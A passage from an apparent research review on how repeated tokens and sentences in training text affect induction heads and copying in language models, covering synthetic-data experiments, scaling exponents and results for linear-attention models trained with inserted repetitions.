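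The difference between the two exponents is weak evidence that repetition affects the onset. Doubling the batch size and doubling the context length both double the number of tokens per update. If only that number mattered, the exponents would be equal, but the one for context length is larger (0.62 against 0.37). Making the context 16 times longer, from 64 to 1,024 tokens, while cutting the batch size to a sixteenth keeps the number of tokens per update the same, but the formula predicts half as many updates before the onset, since 16^(0.62 − 0.37) = 2. In CC-100, a 1,024-token context has about five times as many repeated pairs per token as a 64-token one, so the extra repetition could explain the earlier onset.

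Other evidence weakens this inference. When Aoyama and colleagues refitted the formula to six settings with three runs each, the exponents moved closer together, to 0.59 and 0.47. The Pythia models also fit the formula, although their training text, the Pile, is far more repetitive than CC-100. But they are the only models in the fit with such a large batch, so the exponents may partly reflect the effect of the text.

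Early onset should be judged together with the model's final loss. With the context fixed at 1,024 tokens, increasing the batch size from 4 to 64 made the heads appear after fewer updates and lowered the final loss on held-out text. Beyond 64, the final loss rose again. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so those with larger batches also received fewer updates.

### How much repetition an induction head needs

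To control frequency and reliability separately, Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text. They sampled sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 10,000, using the probabilities with which one token follows another in CC-100. The first half of each sequence contained no repeated tokens. In the second half, they made tokens and pairs recur at chosen rates. They trained 60 models, one for each combination of frequency and reliability, and recorded each model's best prefix-matching score at the end of training.

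The combinations that produced induction heads lay on one side of a fairly clear boundary, which they describe by

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

A fitted score of 0.5 requires a reliability of about 0.16 when the frequency is 0.9. The required reliability rises to 0.20 at a frequency of 0.5, to 0.37 at 0.1 and to 0.89 at 0.01. So heads can form even when few tokens recur, as long as the same token nearly always follows each one.

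Reliability mattered more than frequency. Heads formed when frequency was 0.1 and reliability was 0.3, but not when frequency was 0.3 and reliability was 0.1, although 3% of tokens complete a repeated pair in both cases. In the fitted model, the score is about 2.7 times as sensitive to the logarithm of reliability as to the logarithm of frequency. Counting repeated pairs is therefore not enough to predict whether heads will form. The small recall and image tasks could not have shown this, because they kept reliability at its maximum and varied only how often items recurred.

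The boundary does not apply directly to real text. At 64 tokens, CC-100 has a frequency of 0.17, for which the formula requires a reliability of about 0.30. Its actual reliability is 0.07, yet models trained on ordinary CC-100 text with 64-token contexts form induction heads. Aoyama and colleagues imposed repetition only on the second half of each artificial sequence, but this does not explain the difference. The averages for 32 and 64 tokens imply a reliability of about 0.08 in the second half of a CC-100 chunk, which is still far below what the formula requires.

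A likelier reason is that the artificial text spreads repetition evenly. Every recurring token has the same chance of being followed by its earlier successor, whereas in real text that chance is very high for some tokens and close to zero for others. When the first piece of an unusual surname recurs, the next piece is almost certain, but nearly anything could follow "the". Text with a low average can therefore still contain a group of tokens for which copying works well, and Church's figures for names suggest that there are many of them. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether a uniform rate is a sensible model of language. An experiment could test this explanation by keeping both averages fixed and concentrating the reliable pairs in a few tokens.

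In another set of artificial texts, they varied three properties of the language itself: whether each token affected which token came next, whether tokens fell into categories with similar successors (roughly as nouns and verbs do), and whether token frequencies followed a uniform, Gaussian or Zipfian distribution.

Every version in which tokens affected their successors produced induction heads when frequency and reliability were both 0.9, but no version did when both were 0.1. The other two properties, categories and a Zipfian distribution, mattered only near the boundary. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only with the text that had all three properties. A Zipfian distribution, which helped Chan and colleagues' networks combine copying with memorising, may therefore help a language model learn to copy when there is barely enough repetition.

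Besides the prefix-matching score, which measures a head's attention, Aoyama and colleagues measured how strongly each head's output favoured the correct token. Both measures put the boundary in about the same place. But with frequency and reliability at 0.9, the best head attended very strongly to the right position and had only a moderate effect on the output, weaker than in some models trained with less repetition. Near the boundary, some models with strong heads were still poor at predicting the repeated token. The amount of repetition that produces the sharpest attention may therefore not produce the best copying.

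### Adding repeated sentences to the training text

Lindqvist and Orvieto added repetition to correct a weakness in linear attention. An ordinary transformer keeps the key and value vectors of every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. A linear-attention model instead keeps one matrix S of fixed size in each head. In the simplest version, it adds the product of each new key k and value v to the matrix and reads the result with a query q:

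S_t = S_(t−1) + k_t v_tᵀ

output = S_tᵀ q_t

This makes long texts cheaper to process, but all the stored associations share the same limited space.

Space was not the main problem, however, because a single layer of the size used in the language models could learn to retrieve 3,442 of 4,096 pairs when trained only on recall. A full language model that used DeltaNet, a type of linear attention, copied badly after ordinary training. Given a 2,048-token passage twice in a row, it predicted 56% of the repeated tokens correctly, while the ordinary transformer predicted 95%. With 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet did hardly better than without an earlier copy.

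Training DeltaNet directly on copying raised its copying accuracy to 99.8% at 4,096 tokens. But its accuracy on ordinary text with no earlier copy fell from 49% to 22%. Because replacing language modelling with copying caused this drop, Lindqvist and Orvieto looked for a way to use less copying training.

They trained models of about 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. During the last 20% of training, they copied passages of one or more sentences, averaging 64 tokens, to later places in the same context. The copies were meant to make up 10% of the text, and they replaced new text to keep the total number of tokens the same. With the Llama 2 vocabulary, rare repeated pairs rose from 1.7% to 2.9% of tokens.

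They then tested the models on six sets of documents with questions, using two kinds of prompts. The original prompts either asked for a listed attribute, such as a film's director, or gave a rephrased question to complete. The exact-prefix prompts gave the four words that came just before the answer in the document. For a question about who played the Goblin King in a film, for example, the model had to continue "Goblin King (played by". The exact-prefix prompts test something close to what an induction head does, while the original prompts require the model to connect different wordings.

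| Model and training | Extracting attributes | Answering questions | All six, exact prefix | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four linear-attention models, standard | 15.7% | 27.9% | 39.4% | 30.0 |
| The same, with repeated sentences | 26.6% | 28.6% | 55.2% | 30.7 |
| Ordinary transformer, standard | 52.1% | 29.3% | 68.3% | 30.7 |
| The same, with repeated sentences | 58.2% | 28.3% | 78.1% | 31.4 |

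Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. The table gives the mean over two standard tests of language modelling.

Repetition clearly improved copying from an exact cue, even in the ordinary transformer, which was already good at it. Extraction also improved, probably because a label such as "Director:" often appears in the document in the same form as in the prompt. Accuracy on rephrased questions barely changed, and in the ordinary transformer it fell by a point. The models became better at continuing a passage when the prompt matched its wording, but there was little sign that they could use the context more flexibly.

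Results on a search task support this reading. In one version, the model had to find two random words hidden in a long text. When the prompt repeated the exact words before the answer, repetition raised the accuracy of one linear-attention model, Kimi Delta Attention, from 17% to 75% in 4,000-token contexts. With the standard prompt, its accuracy went from 1% to 2%. On a version with hidden numbers and the standard prompt, repetition lowered the accuracy of the other three linear-attention models from 48% to 21%, from 24% to 11% and from 30% to 7%.

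Perhaps the models were learning to expect the kind of repetition they saw in training, much as the recall networks trained on heavily repeated pairs did badly without them. But the language models, unlike those networks, did learn to copy. They could not apply copying when the cue had a different form.

### How much to add, and when

More copies brought little further benefit. Lindqvist and Orvieto tried several amounts in the Kimi Delta Attention model, with one run for each:

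| Target share of copied text | Extracting attributes | Answering questions | All six, exact prefix | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 30.2% | 43.6% | 2.344 |
| 5% | 29.5% | 30.2% | 56.2% | 2.351 |
| 10% | 31.1% | 30.7% | 58.7% | 2.356 |
| 22% | 32.1% | 30.2% | 61.2% | 2.368 |
| 58% | 29.7% | 28.9% | 60.6% | 2.413 |

Most of the improvement came with the first 5%, while the loss on ordinary text rose with each increase. The model did worse on all three recall measures at 58% than at 22%.

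Repeating whole training sequences gave slightly lower recall than repeating sentences, and harmed language modelling about as much. Sentence copies appear at varied distances and among ordinary text, so the model has to detect where a repeat begins, whereas a full copy lets it continue from one point for thousands of tokens. In smaller models, repeating passages of 8 to 32 tokens helped less than repeating passages averaging 64. These differences are small and come from single runs, so they are only suggestive.

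Timing had a larger effect. In models of about 62 million parameters, a 10% share of copies raised exact-prefix accuracy by 8 percentage points when used only in the last tenth of training, and by 21 points when used throughout. Both models had a loss on ordinary text 0.029 nats higher than the baseline, even though copies replaced about ten times as much new text in the second. The increase in loss therefore seems to come less from missing new text than from learning to predict repeats that ordinary text doesn't contain.

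Lindqvist and Orvieto also tested a separate method, which gives more weight in the loss to tokens that the model predicts much better with a long context than with a short one. This method raised the linear-attention models' scores on the original questions by 4.6 points on average, while repetition raised them by less than one point. It also accounted for most of the improvement in predicting rare pairs whose earlier occurrence was at least 512 tokens back. On those pairs, repetition alone narrowed the gap to the standard transformer from 0.33–0.56 nats to 0.23–0.37, and the two methods together closed it. The larger gains in the study's headline results come from combining the methods, so they overstate the effect of repetition alone.

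None of this tests the plateau law. Most of the experiments added repetition after 80% or 90% of training, and Lindqvist and Orvieto measured final accuracy rather than when copying appeared. Each layer in their models also blends neighbouring tokens before storing them, so the later match can use the preceding token without a separate previous-token head. One layer can therefore perform the function of an induction head, and the delay that arises when two attention patterns depend on each other should matter less.

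### From copying to few-shot learning

A few-shot prompt can contain very little of the repetition that these studies counted. In a list of English sentences with their French translations, the words may all differ from one example to the next, while the format and the relation between each sentence and its translation recur. A model that only continues repeated tokens would reproduce the punctuation but fail to translate a new sentence.

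*Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* cites earlier work that attributes in-context learning in language models to parallel structures, phrases in the same text that follow a similar template. Repeated templates might teach a model to reuse a pattern with new words, but frequency and reliability do not capture them because both require identical tokens. Copying whole sentences does not create parallel structures with new words either. Researchers could test the idea by adding passages that repeat a template with different words to the training data, then comparing few-shot accuracy with that of models trained on the same amount of exact repetition.
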